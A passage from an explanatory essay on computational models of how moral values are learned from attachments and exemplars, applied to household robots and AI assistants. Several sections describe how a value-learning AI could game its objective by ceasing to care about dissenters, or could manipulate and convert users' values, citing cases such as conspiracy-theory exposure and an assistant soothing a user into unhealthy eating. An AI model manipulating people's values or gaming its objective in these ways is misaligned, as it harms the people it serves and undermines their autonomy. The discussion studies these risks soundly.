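So a robot with this objective keeps its owner's values only while it stays attached to her. If she sold it to a neighbour who treats everybody alike, it would stop favouring family once that attachment faded. The serving robot would also change its behaviour after a sale, for a similar reason, but here a designer can decide whether attachments pass to a new owner. The designer could also anchor the learner to what it already believes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero,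 2026) describes a model of opinion by Friedkin and Johnsen in which each person mixes the average of their neighbours' views with their own original view. People in that model usually settle into lasting disagreement. An anchored robot would keep its convictions for longer, but it would also be slower to give up mistaken ones.

### Caregivers and exemplars in the simulations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran the full version of this process on their made-up society of 20 agents. Each agent acted as caregiver to one learner, who used inferred weights. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) reports results for attachments of 0.1, 1 and 10.

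Learners with the strongest attachment took on their own caregiver's values and little else, which preserved differences between households. Those with the weakest attachment came to care about many agents and ended up near the average of their group, which reduced those differences. Further blending of values could remove moral variety altogether. Tomašev and colleagues describe a classic model by DeGroot in which everybody repeatedly averages their neighbours' opinions. Under mild conditions on who is connected to whom, the whole network converges on one view.

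Blending people's values can cancel out some of their errors. Tomašev and colleagues cite a theorem that the error of a group's average equals the average error of its members minus their diversity. If there is a right weight to give strangers, and people miss it in different directions, a learner that averages their weights will do better than a typical member of the group. The benefit shrinks when everyone makes the same mistake. External alignment is prone to this because it gives extra influence to relatives and fellow group members, who have often learned their values from one another.

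The next simulations added a moral exemplar, a person whom learners admire and whose values they may adopt. This saint-like figure put high weights on indirect reciprocity and on all people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have in mind figures like Martin Luther King Jr. and Mother Teresa, who they think inspire people to adopt impartial values as well as copy particular good deeds. When the learners' attachment to the exemplar rose from 0.1 to 10, with their attachment to the caregiver fixed at 1, they went from mixing the caregiver's and exemplar's values to holding mostly the exemplar's.

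Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also studied exemplars across generations, with each generation learning from the one before. They introduced an impartial exemplar into a society that strongly favoured kin and in-group, and the exemplar influenced either 25 or 75 per cent of the agents. Values shifted within one generation, and the shift was larger when the exemplar influenced more agents. The change lasted after the exemplar was gone, because the agents who had taken on the new values raised the next learners. It did not grow, however, and the researchers note that it may eventually fade. When later generations also remembered the exemplar, values kept shifting. The researchers compare this to the rituals around sainthood, through which people remember the good deeds of someone they never met.

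These results show little about human psychology. The objective requires the simulated learners to average the values of people they are attached to, so a strong attachment to an exemplar was bound to move their values towards the exemplar's. The simulations are more useful for comparing kinds of influence. They suggest that an exemplar's reach and how long people remember them both matter, and that a brief influence on a quarter of a society can have a lasting but modest effect.

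### When the exemplar is a demagogue

The objective does not require the exemplar to be good. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that a charismatic dictator or demagogue can lead people to put more weight on their in-group at the expense of broader principles. They set the strength of each attachment by hand and do not model why people come to admire anyone, so an attachment of 10 works the same way whether the exemplar is a saint or a tyrant.

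The effects on the learner's later education differ, however, because an impartial exemplar brings more people into the average that forms her values, including those who might object to the exemplar, while a demagogue removes the likely objectors. The earlier example can be extended with a demagogue, D, who belongs to the child's in-group and holds (0.1, 0.9, 0). If she forms an attachment of 10 to D and keeps her attachment of 1 to C, she settles near (0.164, 0.801, 0.035). Her concern for K falls from 0.19 to 0.035, and K's share in the average falls from 7 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, although K has the most to complain about. If she had instead formed the attachment of 10 to K, with no D, she would have settled near (0.165, 0.169, 0.665), and her concern for J would have risen from 0.59 to 0.83.

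Demagogues also tend to supply an enemy. If the child has an attachment of 1 to C and of −1 to K, her total concern for K is negative, and the objective rewards her for moving away from K's values. If weights cannot fall below zero, she settles near (0.52, 0.48, 0). She loses all concern for people in general, which even C has a little of, because K, whom she hates, values it.

One remedy is to cap attachments. If the child's attachment to D could be no stronger than her attachment to C, she would settle near (0.292, 0.597, 0.111), which still heavily favours the in-group but gives K about three times as much concern as she would without the cap. However, the cap would also limit a saint's influence, and it wouldn't help a child whose caregiver and neighbours all share D's opinions. Using the weighted median instead of the average would stop a minority influence from moving the learner's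 values far from everyone else's, but a demagogue who commanded more than half of the learner's concern would then determine her values completely.

A designer could also decide which people qualify as exemplars, but only with an existing standard for telling saints from demagogues. The machine would then get an important part of its morality from the designer rather than from the people it cares about. This may well be acceptable, since parents also try to keep their children away from certain preachers, but it means that external alignment cannot be the whole of a machine's moral education.

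Much of the trouble comes from using a single number, the learner's concern for a person, to set both how much it will do for that person and how much it will learn from them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that giving concern both roles is a substantial claim. In ordinary life the two often differ. A father may care more about his two-year-old than about anyone else, but he doesn't move his moral views towards hers, and he may take moral advice from a judge for whom he feels no affection. Giving the learner a separate measure of moral trust would solve the father's case. It would also let a machine look after an admirer of D without coming to admire D.

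The designer would still have to say what earns trust. Success and status are risky criteria, even though people do imitate the successful. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues observe that if learners attach themselves to such people, moral values will spread much as traits do under natural selection. Whatever values happen to go with success will then multiply, including those of a demagogue who wins elections. A better test would be how a person treats those who can do nothing for them, but a learner can apply it only if it already has some idea of what good treatment is.

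### Closing the gap by caring less

The formula computes concern from the weights the learner already holds, $\hat w_L$, not from the weights it is choosing. If the new weights also determined concern, the learner could avoid the penalty for disagreeing with someone by choosing weights that make it stop caring about that person.

In the original example, at the resting point of (0.409, 0.401, 0.190), the child's total penalty for disagreement is 0.178, of which 0.106 comes from K, who holds very different views. If her concern instead changes along with the weights she is considering, the total penalty is lowest at about (0.53, 0.47, 0), where it is 0.126. The objective was supposed to bring her closer to others, but at this point she puts no weight on people in general, which is less than anyone in the example does, and her disagreement with K no longer adds to the penalty.

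Fixing concern at its current level prevents this within a single round, because the child can reduce the penalty only by moving towards K. But her choice affects her concern in the next round, and a learner that planned several rounds ahead could exploit this. If it held (0.53, 0.47, 0), its penalty would be 0.126 in every round instead of 0.178. The safeguard therefore depends on the learner ignoring how its choices affect its later concern. Training a reinforcement learning system on this objective to do well over a long period would remove the safeguard, even with the formula unchanged.

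A learner could also reduce its conflict with someone by valuing that person less. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues hold attachments fixed while the learner sets its weights, but mention that in life attachments may weaken. Their example is a father with homophobic views whose child turns out to be gay, and who might resolve the conflict by loving the child less. A robot that could adjust its own attachments could stop caring about anyone it found hard to agree with.

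If the learner had to divide a fixed total of concern among people, it could not become indifferent to everyone. But it could still shift its concern to people who already agreed with it, and if it controlled its attachments, it could reach a perfect score by caring only about one like-minded person. If many learners did this, they would probably split into camps. Tomašev and colleagues describe models in which people are influenced only by others with similar opinions, and these populations break up into separate groups.

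As a more reliable reply, the designer could set a minimum weight for every person and prevent the process that adjusts the learner's values from changing its attachments. K would then always have some weight. The minimum is a moral commitment the designer makes for the machine, and people who believe they owe outsiders nothing will not share it. Without the minimum, though, the learner always has an incentive to care least about the people it could learn the most from.

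### Closing the gap by changing other people

The simulated learners could change only their own values, and the values of the people they learned from were fixed. A household robot talks to people every day, so it could change their values too. If its training rewards a small gap between its values and theirs, the training will also reinforce any behaviour that brings their values closer to the robot's.

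K's disagreement makes up about 60 per cent of the cost at the child's resting point, so the child would gain most by converting K. If K adopted C's values, the total cost would drop from 0.178 to 0.062 per round. Even if persuading K added a one-off 1 unit to the child's cost, the reduction would make up for it within nine rounds. The more a learner cares about K, the stronger its incentive to change K's opinions, and a learner that didn't care about K would have no such incentive.

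Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied the general problem before anyone applied it to moral weights. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. They let the person's reward function, $\theta$, change over time, partly in response to what the machine does. An outcome can then be good by the person's current standards and bad by their future ones, so somebody has to decide which standards count.

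Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this and values the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction, scoring each step by the values he holds at that step, will leave him alone if it plans one step ahead. If it plans two steps ahead, converting him and leaving him alone score the same, and if it plans three or more, it will convert him. They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and no way back to the first. If the person's average satisfaction after the change exceeds the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

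The same reasoning applies to external alignment if we replace satisfaction with agreement. The child has to convert K only once, and K then agrees with it permanently. If training rewards what works, the machine can learn to do this without malice or any concept of persuasion.

A natural fix is to measure the gap against the values people had at the start. The robot would keep a record of its owner's original moral weights, so it would gain no reward by changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues found two problems with this kind of objective. It ignores later changes of mind that the robot didn't cause, so if the owner came to think she had been unfair to strangers, the robot would still follow her old views. It can also reward the robot for preventing her views from changing. For example, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him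 one, and to pull him back if he starts to change his mind.

Alternatively, the robot could aim for the values its owner would have had if the robot had never come into her house. This lets her values change but removes the robot's reward for changing them. However, the robot would need a good estimate of how she would have lived without it. It would also get no credit for useful influence, such as telling her how badly the stranger had fallen. A stricter rule would forbid any behaviour that changes how her values develop. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy that satisfied this rule was to do nothing.

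Carroll and colleagues propose a test that allows some influence. A policy passes if every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer it to the machine doing nothing. Teaching someone to read would probably pass. Converting K would fail, because the present K would object. The test protects people from conversion very well, but it too often leaves inaction as the only choice, because moral change usually means becoming someone one's earlier self would have disapproved of. They compared eight objectives in all. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical, and they doubt that a straightforward solution exists.

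Later work has moved from seeking a single correct objective to regulating influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including interaction with whoever is trying to measure those preferences. In a well-known experiment that they cite, people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were the same. A robot that asks its owner whether a neighbour ought to put his own brother first may therefore help to create the answer. If so, any machine that learns values from people will influence them to some degree, so it cannot follow a rule against all influence.

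Kanwal and Tran would instead judge how a person's values develop over time. They want this development to be coherent, well grounded in fact and something the person endorses on reflection. They also want to limit manipulation and preserve people's ability to act when the future is uncertain. They point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, and that many people think they should. Applied to K, their standard would rule out flattery and lies but allow an honest argument.

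Endorsement is the weak point, because a successful manipulator also produces it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse her unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly, and afterwards she approves of what it did. For her endorsement to count, she would have to know how the assistant changed her mind, and even then it would be worth knowing what she would have said beforehand.

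Tomašev and colleagues show that a machine can hold people's values in place without having any incentive to do so. In their model, each person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values and acts on it. Regular use pulls the person back towards that estimate, which is always slightly out of date. Meanwhile the social environment drifts, and the person tries to keep up by learning from experience. For one person facing steady drift, the distance by which they trail the environment, counted in steps of drift, is

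$$\text{lag} = \frac{\kappa + \lambda}{\lambda\,\ell},$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is how fast it updates its estimate, and $\ell$ is how fast the person learns. With their default values of 0.1 for $\lambda$ and 0.05 for $\ell$, a person whom the assistant doesn't influence trails by 20 steps. A pull of 0.1 doubles this to 40, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120.

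The gap between the person and the assistant is $1/\lambda$, or 10 steps, in all three cases. Comparing the assistant's values with its user's therefore can't distinguish a harmless assistant from one that has multiplied the user's lag by six. In simulations of 1,000 people, those with a strong pull also took much longer to recover from a sudden change in the environment. After an extreme change, they stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily, because each person still agreed with their own assistant.

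This model assumes that the environment has a best set of values and that keeping up with it is good for people. That is reasonable for customs that help people coordinate, but much less so for moral weights, because a society can drift towards cruelty, and a person would then be better for lagging behind. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claim for their measure and accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. But the pull has the same effect whichever way values drift, so an assistant that slows all change in values will delay improvements as well as corruption.

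Tomašev and colleagues mainly suggest making assistants adapt. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 cuts the lag under a strong pull from 120 steps to 40, because the assistant no longer holds people to such an old picture of themselves. A learner with external alignment would also need to keep re-estimating the values of the people around it. But fast updating does not solve the problem of a learner that profits from converting K, because the learner would only register the conversion sooner. Detecting this would require comparing people who live with such machines to similar people who do not. If everyone had an assistant, as Tomašev and colleagues assume, there would be no such comparison group.

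## Revising a moral theory to fit one's attachments

A learner that sets its values by matching other people's can spread a moral view but cannot start one. External alignment gives it the average of other people's weights, with each person counted by the learner's concern for them. Suppose that nobody the learner cares about gives principle $p$ more than $w^p_{\max}$. Then, as long as no concern is negative,

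$$w_L^p = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}\, w_i^p}{\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}} \le \frac{\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}\, w^p_{\max}}{\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}} = w^p_{\max},$$

so the learner never gives a principle more weight than the most committed person does. A child can still end up with a mixture of weights that nobody else holds. But if nobody in a village gives people in general more than 0.1, no child who learns by matching the villagers will do so either, and nor will her own children.

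Hatred can move a learner past this limit, because the learner moves away from the values of people it hates, and so can mistakes about what other people value. But neither explains how a society comes to care about people whom hardly anyone there cared about before. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues want to explain the changes in racial attitudes and women's rights over the past hundred years, and the much faster change in attitudes to same-sex marriage. They therefore add internal alignment, the meta-value of holding moral weights that fit one's own attachments.

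### The gap between feeling and theory

Internal alignment also takes the form of a score that the learner tries to raise:

$$U_{\text{internal}}(w_L \mid \hat w_L) = -\sum_i \Big[\alpha_{L,i}(\hat w_L) - \sum_p w_L^p f^p(L,i)\Big]^2$$

For each person $i$, the bracket compares the learner's present concern for that person, including any attachment, with the concern that the weights under consideration would produce on their own. A learner with no attachments already has a perfect score, so it keeps its weights.

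In a variant of the earlier example with three principles (kin, in-group and all people), everyone the child knows has the weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so she has learned the same weights. As before, she has an attachment of 1 to her caregiver, C, and J is an unrelated member of her in-group. She makes friends with T, an outsider, and forms an attachment of 0.3 to him.

| Person | Principles that apply | Concern from old weights | Concern including attachment | Concern from new weights |
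|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Kin, in-group, all people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| J | In-group, all people | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T | All people | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Her best new weights are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Only the all-people principle covers T, so she has to raise its weight by 0.3 to account for her feeling for him. She takes the 0.3 from the in-group principle, because the weights must add up to 1. Her concern for J doesn't change, since the in-group and all-people principles both apply to him. No weights can account for her attachment to C, because all three principles already apply to C. The child now gives the all-people principle four times as much weight as the in-group principle, and her concern for outsiders she has never met also rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

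The revision creates a new gap, because her concern for T is now 0.4 from her weights plus the same 0.3 from attachment. If she kept revising without restraint, she would reach (0, 0, 1) in five rounds and give her own family no special weight.

In their simulations of whole societies, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combine the two meta-values and look for the point where they balance. If the child counts both equally, her values settle near (0.467, 0.367, 0.167). With an attachment of 1 to T, they settle near (0.414, 0.314, 0.273). Taking other people's values into account moderates her own, but hers still go well beyond those of anyone she could have copied.

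### Loving a saint and loving a sinner

How far a friendship broadens someone's values depends on who the friend is. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a learner surrounded by parochial people, who favour their kin and in-group, and gave it one new friend, with an attachment of strength 1. When the friend belonged to its in-group, the learner shifted weight from kin to the in-group. When the friend was an outsider who belonged to the wider cooperative community, the learner moved towards indirect reciprocity. Only an outsider from beyond that community, whom they call a "sinner", led the learner to put a high weight on all people.

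The formula explains this pattern. An attachment raises the weight of whatever principles cover the friend, and a narrow principle is enough if one applies. A learner that befriends an admirable foreigner may therefore come to value cooperative foreigners. If the foreigner is disreputable, the only principle that applies is common humanity.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues contrast loving a sinner with loving a saint. A prejudiced white person who comes to admire Martin Luther King Jr. can copy his impartial values, which is external alignment. Someone who loves a sinner has no such values to copy, because the sinner's values presumably conflict with those of the other people the learner cares about. The learner can still revise their moral theory to fit this attachment by caring more about everyone.

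Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use Huckleberry Finn's friendship with Jim, an escaped slave, as an example of loving a sinner. By the standards Huck has learned, Jim is a sinner because he has run away from his owner and plans to steal his own children if he can't buy them. In their account, the friendship leads Huck to revise his moral weights to include Jim, and perhaps other black people too.

### What Huckleberry Finn changed

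Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the story very differently. In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's novel, Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white, and he says white. Bennett points out that every reason Huck considers favors giving Jim up. For instance, Miss Watson owns Jim and has never harmed Huck. Only Huck's feeling for his friend weighs against these reasons, and he lies because, as he sees it, he is too weak to do the right thing.

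Afterwards Huck still thinks he has done wrong. It does not occur to him that slavery might be wrong, or that a person cannot be owned and so cannot be stolen. He concludes that morality is too much trouble and resolves to do "whichever come handiest at the time". On Bennett's reading, Huck gives up his moral theory without revising it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite Bennett's paper, but in a passage about people who live with an inconsistency.

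Their model can accommodate Bennett's Huck because attachment already counts towards concern, so Huck can protect Jim without changing any of his weights. If he had revised them, he would treat a runaway he had never met differently. With such a stranger, Bennett's Huck would have only his mood to go on. Bennett thinks principles are worth having for this reason, because they keep people from acting badly when they feel mean, angry or depressed. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) addresses a separate question, whether Huck deserves praise even though he doesn't believe he ought to help Jim, and rejects James Montmarquet's argument that he doesn't deserve it.

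Bennett's example of a revised morality is the poet Wilfred Owen. The First World War turned Owen from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. In one poem, he describes a man dying in a gas attack and calls it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting. Bennett admits that he can't document Owen's change of conscience in detail. Still, Owen illustrates internal alignment better than Huck does, because he rejected a general principle after seeing what it did to particular people.

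### Comparing one case with another

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues took their inspiration for internal alignment from moral consistency reasoning, which the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described in 2012. On this account, people dislike responding differently to cases they regard as morally alike.

Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, recounts the case of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed near death at a family's door while on the run from the Nazis. The mother reluctantly decided that the family had to surrender him, since the Nazis would kill them all if they discovered him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in trouble. The idea of that family surrendering Marius repelled her. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and the family felt bound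 to save Jan.

In Campbell and Kumar's account, the mother first has a quick emotional response to each case. She then reasons more slowly and recognizes that the cases are similar although her responses differ, and the mismatch makes her uncomfortable enough to want to resolve it. She can change the response that seems weaker or look for a relevant difference between the cases. If she thinks she has found one, she can test it against a new case, and the process begins again.

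Paulo illustrates the last step with Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people would ruin a new suit to save a child from drowning in a pond, but many feel no duty to give what the suit cost to help a starving child abroad. They may say that plenty of others could help the starving child. Singer replies by imagining idle bystanders around the pond. If their presence doesn't excuse anyone from saving the drowning child, it is hard to see why the existence of other potential donors should excuse anyone from helping the starving one.

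Moral consistency reasoning can stop once the mother has changed her mind about Jan, and Paulo objects that it does not form a more general rule. Internal alignment changes the general weights directly, so a feeling for one person affects how the learner treats everyone the same principle covers. This gives a single friendship much more influence but removes a safeguard. The mother checked whether Jan and Marius were alike in the ways that mattered, whereas the child in the example never asks whether other outsiders resemble T.

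The reasoning also depends on whom people count as part of their group. Paulo notes that the mother could see Jan as one of her own because he was Norwegian. If she had seen him as an outsider, the difference in her responses might not have troubled her. Marius could then have asked whether it was right to treat Jan as an outsider, but she might have thought it was.

Philosophers disagree about how often people change their minds in this way. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, found that Kumar and Campbell's evidence comes from three papers about the order in which people judge trolley problems. In one, people judged whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by pushing him or by an action that caused his death as a side effect. They were more likely to rate the two alike if they judged the pushing case first. Kumar and Campbell think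 these people wanted to be consistent. But none of the studies was designed to test this, there are several other possible explanations, and trolley problems have little to do with whether people come to value outsiders.

Kumar and May are more optimistic. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, they argue that three forms of moral reasoning, including consistency reasoning, can change attitudes and behaviour on issues such as gay rights and eating meat. Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

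### Friendships that change a society

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also simulated internal alignment over many generations. They started with their society of 20 agents, all parochial, with no saints to copy. In each generation, new learners set their weights using both meta-values, and 5, 15 or 25 per cent of them also formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver.

When the simulation assigned these attachments at random, about half of them linked members of different groups. At a rate of 5 per cent, values changed very little. At 15 per cent, the society shifted completely to impartial principles, but only after many generations. At 25 per cent, which in a society of 20 means five new attachments per generation, only two or three of them to outsiders, impartial principles dominated after three generations.

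People usually make friends with those they meet, so the researchers ran the simulations again with attachments that depended on contact. At 5 per cent there was now almost no change. At 25 per cent, impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake parochial ones. The society had as much affection as before, but much less of it went to outsiders, whom the agents rarely met.

With internal alignment switched off, weights hardly changed at any rate of attachment, as the limit on averaging would suggest. A learner who befriends a parochial outsider and only matches his values cannot learn impartiality from him.

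The simulated society had two groups of equal size with similar values, and the researchers again set the attachments by hand, so the numbers of generations are not predictions about real societies. The comparison between random and contact-based attachments is more informative, because it suggests that segregation can greatly slow moral change even when people are equally ready to make friends and to revise their views.

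Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that this kind of revision may help explain why attitudes to women and gay people have changed faster than attitudes to other races, religions and nationalities. Someone may have to experience an inconsistency many times before it changes their values, which requires continued contact. They think novels like *Uncle Tom's Cabin* can partly substitute for contact by making readers feel the inconsistency repeatedly. A moral exemplar who describes their own change of heart might be especially effective, because other people can both copy the exemplar's values and learn to examine their own.

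But contact cannot be the whole explanation. Men have lived with wives, mothers and daughters in every society, including those that gave women almost no rights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people often love their spouses and neighbours without changing their moral views. They may believe that others rightly occupy a different place in the moral order, so loving someone in that place doesn't feel inconsistent.

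### The moral ratchet

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether affection for one's own group would undo this progress. They started with an impartial society and let agents form attachments mostly to their kin and in-group. The average weights barely changed. The researchers call this a "moral ratchet effect" because values can move towards impartiality, but further attachments to the in-group don't move them back. Their explanation is that an impartial theory already values members of the in-group, so affection for them creates no inconsistency.

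Any attachment opens a gap in the formula, but the learner can sometimes narrow it without caring less about outsiders. Suppose everyone in the small example holds the impartial weights of 0.1 on kin, 0.1 on the in-group and 0.8 on all people, and the child forms an attachment of 0.3 to J instead of T. If she counts both meta-values equally, her weights settle near 0.05, 0.12 and 0.82. The in-group and all-people principles both cover J, so her attachment to him raises their weights and lowers the weight on kin.

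Hatred has the opposite effect. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave a learner in an impartial society an attachment of −1 to one person. When the learner hated someone in its own group, its values narrowed to kin and direct reciprocity. When it hated a cooperative outsider, it moved weight from all people to its in-group. They suggest that being the victim of a crime could cause a similar shift in a person. In the small example, an attachment of −0.3 to T lowers the child's weight on all people from 0.80 to 0.74. This change is about as large as the increase from 0.10 to 0.17 that affection of the same strength produced in the parochial society.

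The generational simulations included only positive attachments, so they don't show whether an impartial society would survive an ordinary amount of hatred. The word "ratchet" therefore suggests more security than the simulations establish. The danger would be greatest where people make friends within their own group and know outsiders mainly from reports of their crimes. Hatred of outsiders would then steadily narrow people's values, and affection for their own group would do little to change those values.

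### Other ways to become consistent

Instead of revising her weights, the child could reconcile her theory with her friendship by letting the friendship fade or by starting to count T as one of her own group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention the second option for the homophobic father, who could redraw the boundary of his group just far enough to include his gay child.

If the child counted T as a member of the in-group, her original weights would assign him a concern of 0.5, close to the 0.4 she feels for him. Her concern for all other outsiders would stay at 0.1. If she let the friendship fade, her concern for everyone outside the group, including T, would be 0.1. Either change would largely remove the inconsistency, as revising her weights did, but only the revision raised her concern for outsiders she hasn't met, from 0.1 to 0.4.

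People can also keep both their principles and the feelings that conflict with them. Bennett's example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler praised SS men for acting against their human sympathies without losing them, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions that his doctor attributed to the conflict. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have felt no such conflict. He taught that the saints in heaven will feel no pity for the damned, because they will know that God feels none.

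Edwards was the more consistent of the two, and Himmler would have become more consistent by feeling less. We therefore can't use consistency to show that they should have changed their principles rather than their feelings. A rule that feelings always override principles would be no better. Bennett describes a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when she tries to hand it to the doctor. Out of sympathy, she wants to hold on to the child, but she ought to let the doctor examine it. Bennett thinks people should expose their principles to pressure from their sympathies without promising in advance to give way.

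According to Rehren and Blunden, Kumar and Campbell reply that consistency reasoning tends to improve people's morals when they also have accurate beliefs about whether groups differ in ways that matter and what harm their members suffer. This is a good answer for many hatreds. A man who despises all foreigners because one robbed him may change his mind if he learns that most are honest. The answer helps less with someone like Himmler, who knew what his victims suffered.

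Internal alignment in the 2017 model lacks even this check. An attachment affects the learner's weights equally whether it comes from years of friendship or from a false rumour. A designer who wanted a robot to revise its values in this way could stop it from changing its attachments or redrawing its groups, so that it had to change its weights instead. The designer could also let affection but not hatred change the weights, which would make the ratchet more secure. However, people could then change the robot's values by winning its affection. Its owner might also object if it gave family less weight than she does because it had made friends with a stranger.

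## Experiments on how people take on others' values

The saints and demagogues that changed learners' values existed only in simulations, where a learner does whatever its objective requires. If the model also describes people, they should infer the values behind someone's choices as well as remember the choices, and then change their own values to match. They should change them more for people they care about, because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues define external alignment so that a learner weights each person's values by how much it cares about that person.

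The games in which people predicted each other's generosity suggest that people infer values from choices. It is harder to show that they adopt those values. A daughter may share her mother's views because she loves her, or because they share a home, a town and probably a religion. Experimenters therefore have to vary whose values people encounter, or how close they are to that person, and see what changes.

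### Valuing a person's values without adopting them

In *Moral alchemy*, Magid and Schulz (2017) use the title term for cases in which something morally neutral gains moral importance only because a loved one cares about it. One example involves Pogs, small coloured discs that children collected in the 1990s. An adult who steps on a Pog has done nothing wrong. But if a child told his father that Pogs are the best thing ever, and the father called them stupid and snapped one in two, Magid and Schulz argue that most people would be morally appalled. A steep staircase is not a case of moral alchemy, because it endangers a toddler whether or not the toddler cares about it.

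A father who looks after his son's Pogs cares about his son's values without adopting them, much as the serving robot acts on its owner's values without holding them. Once the boy loses interest, his father can throw the Pogs away. But Magid and Schulz don't think the father is pretending, because he would probably feel guilty about destroying a Pog even if no one saw him.

The difference matters more when the loved one's values are moral. Magid and Schulz describe a gay woman whose parents believe that homosexuality is wrong. She may be certain they are mistaken and still feel guilty about upsetting them. External alignment would move her own moral weights towards her parents'. If she only values their values, she keeps her own view but also worries about upsetting them.

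Magid and Schulz tested for moral alchemy in two online experiments with adults. The first had 214 participants after exclusions. Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they endorsed 21 statements, each from a different area, such as dress, scholarship, religion or harm. About half then thought of an adult they loved, and the rest thought of a casual acquaintance. They rated how strongly that person would endorse a second statement from each area. Finally, they were asked to rate a third set of statements as they thought most people would. These said that it is wrong not to do something, such as keep one's hair neat.

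The second experiment, with 269 participants, changed only the last step. Participants placed each statement on a scale from conventions, like putting the napkin on the left, through personal values to morals. In both experiments, Magid and Schulz expected higher final ratings from participants who had thought of a loved one, but only in areas where the loved one cared more than the participant did.

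| Average final rating | Thought of a loved one | Thought of an acquaintance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, other person cared more | 61.0 | 57.4 | 3.6 |
| Experiment 1, other person did not care more | 59.7 | 58.5 | 1.2 |
| Experiment 2, other person cared more | 48.1 | 45.6 | 2.5 |
| Experiment 2, other person did not care more | 48.4 | 48.2 | 0.2 |

The results fit the prediction, but the effects are small, as Magid and Schulz acknowledge. The results are also less certain than the reported p-values of 0.002 and 0.037 suggest. The tests treated each rating as a separate observation (about 2,100 in the first experiment), although each participant gave about ten. Some people rate everything harshly, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten from different people. The second result might not be statistically significant in a test that accounted for this.

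It is also unclear whether the effect is limited to areas where the loved one cares more. In the first experiment, the difference was 3.6 points in those areas and 1.2 in the others. These figures differ by only about one and a half standard errors, even if every rating is treated as independent, and the same is true of the second experiment.

Neither experiment gives much evidence that trivial matters become moral ones. In both, ratings rose most, by more than ten points, for statements about protecting nature and listening to people unlike oneself, which many people already regard as moral. Ratings for dress and neatness, the areas most like Pogs, rose by less than three points in the first experiment and fell by four or five in the second. Each area had few ratings, so these figures are rough.

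The experiments compare people who are close with people who are not, but they do not test whether participants adopted anyone's values. Participants rated their own views before they thought about the other person and never rated them again. The final question was about most people's opinions. Magid and Schulz chose it because their theory allows a person's own view to stay the same. The experiments also relied on participants' reports of what their loved ones valued. Someone who thinks most people care more about neatness than she does may assume the same of her mother, without either belief causing the other. Magid and Schulz suggest that future experiments control what participants learn about a loved one's values.

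A larger study, *Binding moral values gain importance in the presence of close others*, did ask people about their own values. Its 2,016 participants reported whom they were with at that moment, if anyone, and how important various moral values were to them. Binding values, such as loyalty and respect for authority, tie people to their groups. People rated these values as more important when they were with someone close. But the researchers did not decide who was with whom, and people who prize loyalty may simply spend more time with their families. Being with someone close could also remind people of values they already held.

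### Learning a stranger's sense of fairness

To test whether people adopt someone else's values, researchers need to see how they act for themselves before and after they encounter those values. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) did this in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, using the Ultimatum Game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a receiver, and both get their shares if the receiver accepts, but neither gets anything if the receiver refuses.

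A receiver offered 10 cents faces disadvantageous inequality, because the other player would get more, while one offered 90 cents faces advantageous inequality. The two splits are equally uneven, but people often refuse the first and rarely refuse the second, where refusing would cost them 90 cents. Aversion to disadvantageous inequality appears at about age 4. Aversion to advantageous inequality appears at about age 8, and many adults never show it, so it is hard to teach.

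The first experiment had 200 American adults. They first played as receivers, responding to five offers at each of five levels, which gave them about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 cents. They then responded to 20 offers at each level on behalf of another receiver, called the teacher, with no effect on their own pay. After each decision, they saw what the teacher would have preferred. Half of the participants had a one-sided teacher, who usually refused offers that gave her less than the proposer but accepted those that gave her more. The other half had an even-handed teacher, who usually refused both. Finally, all participants played for themselves again.

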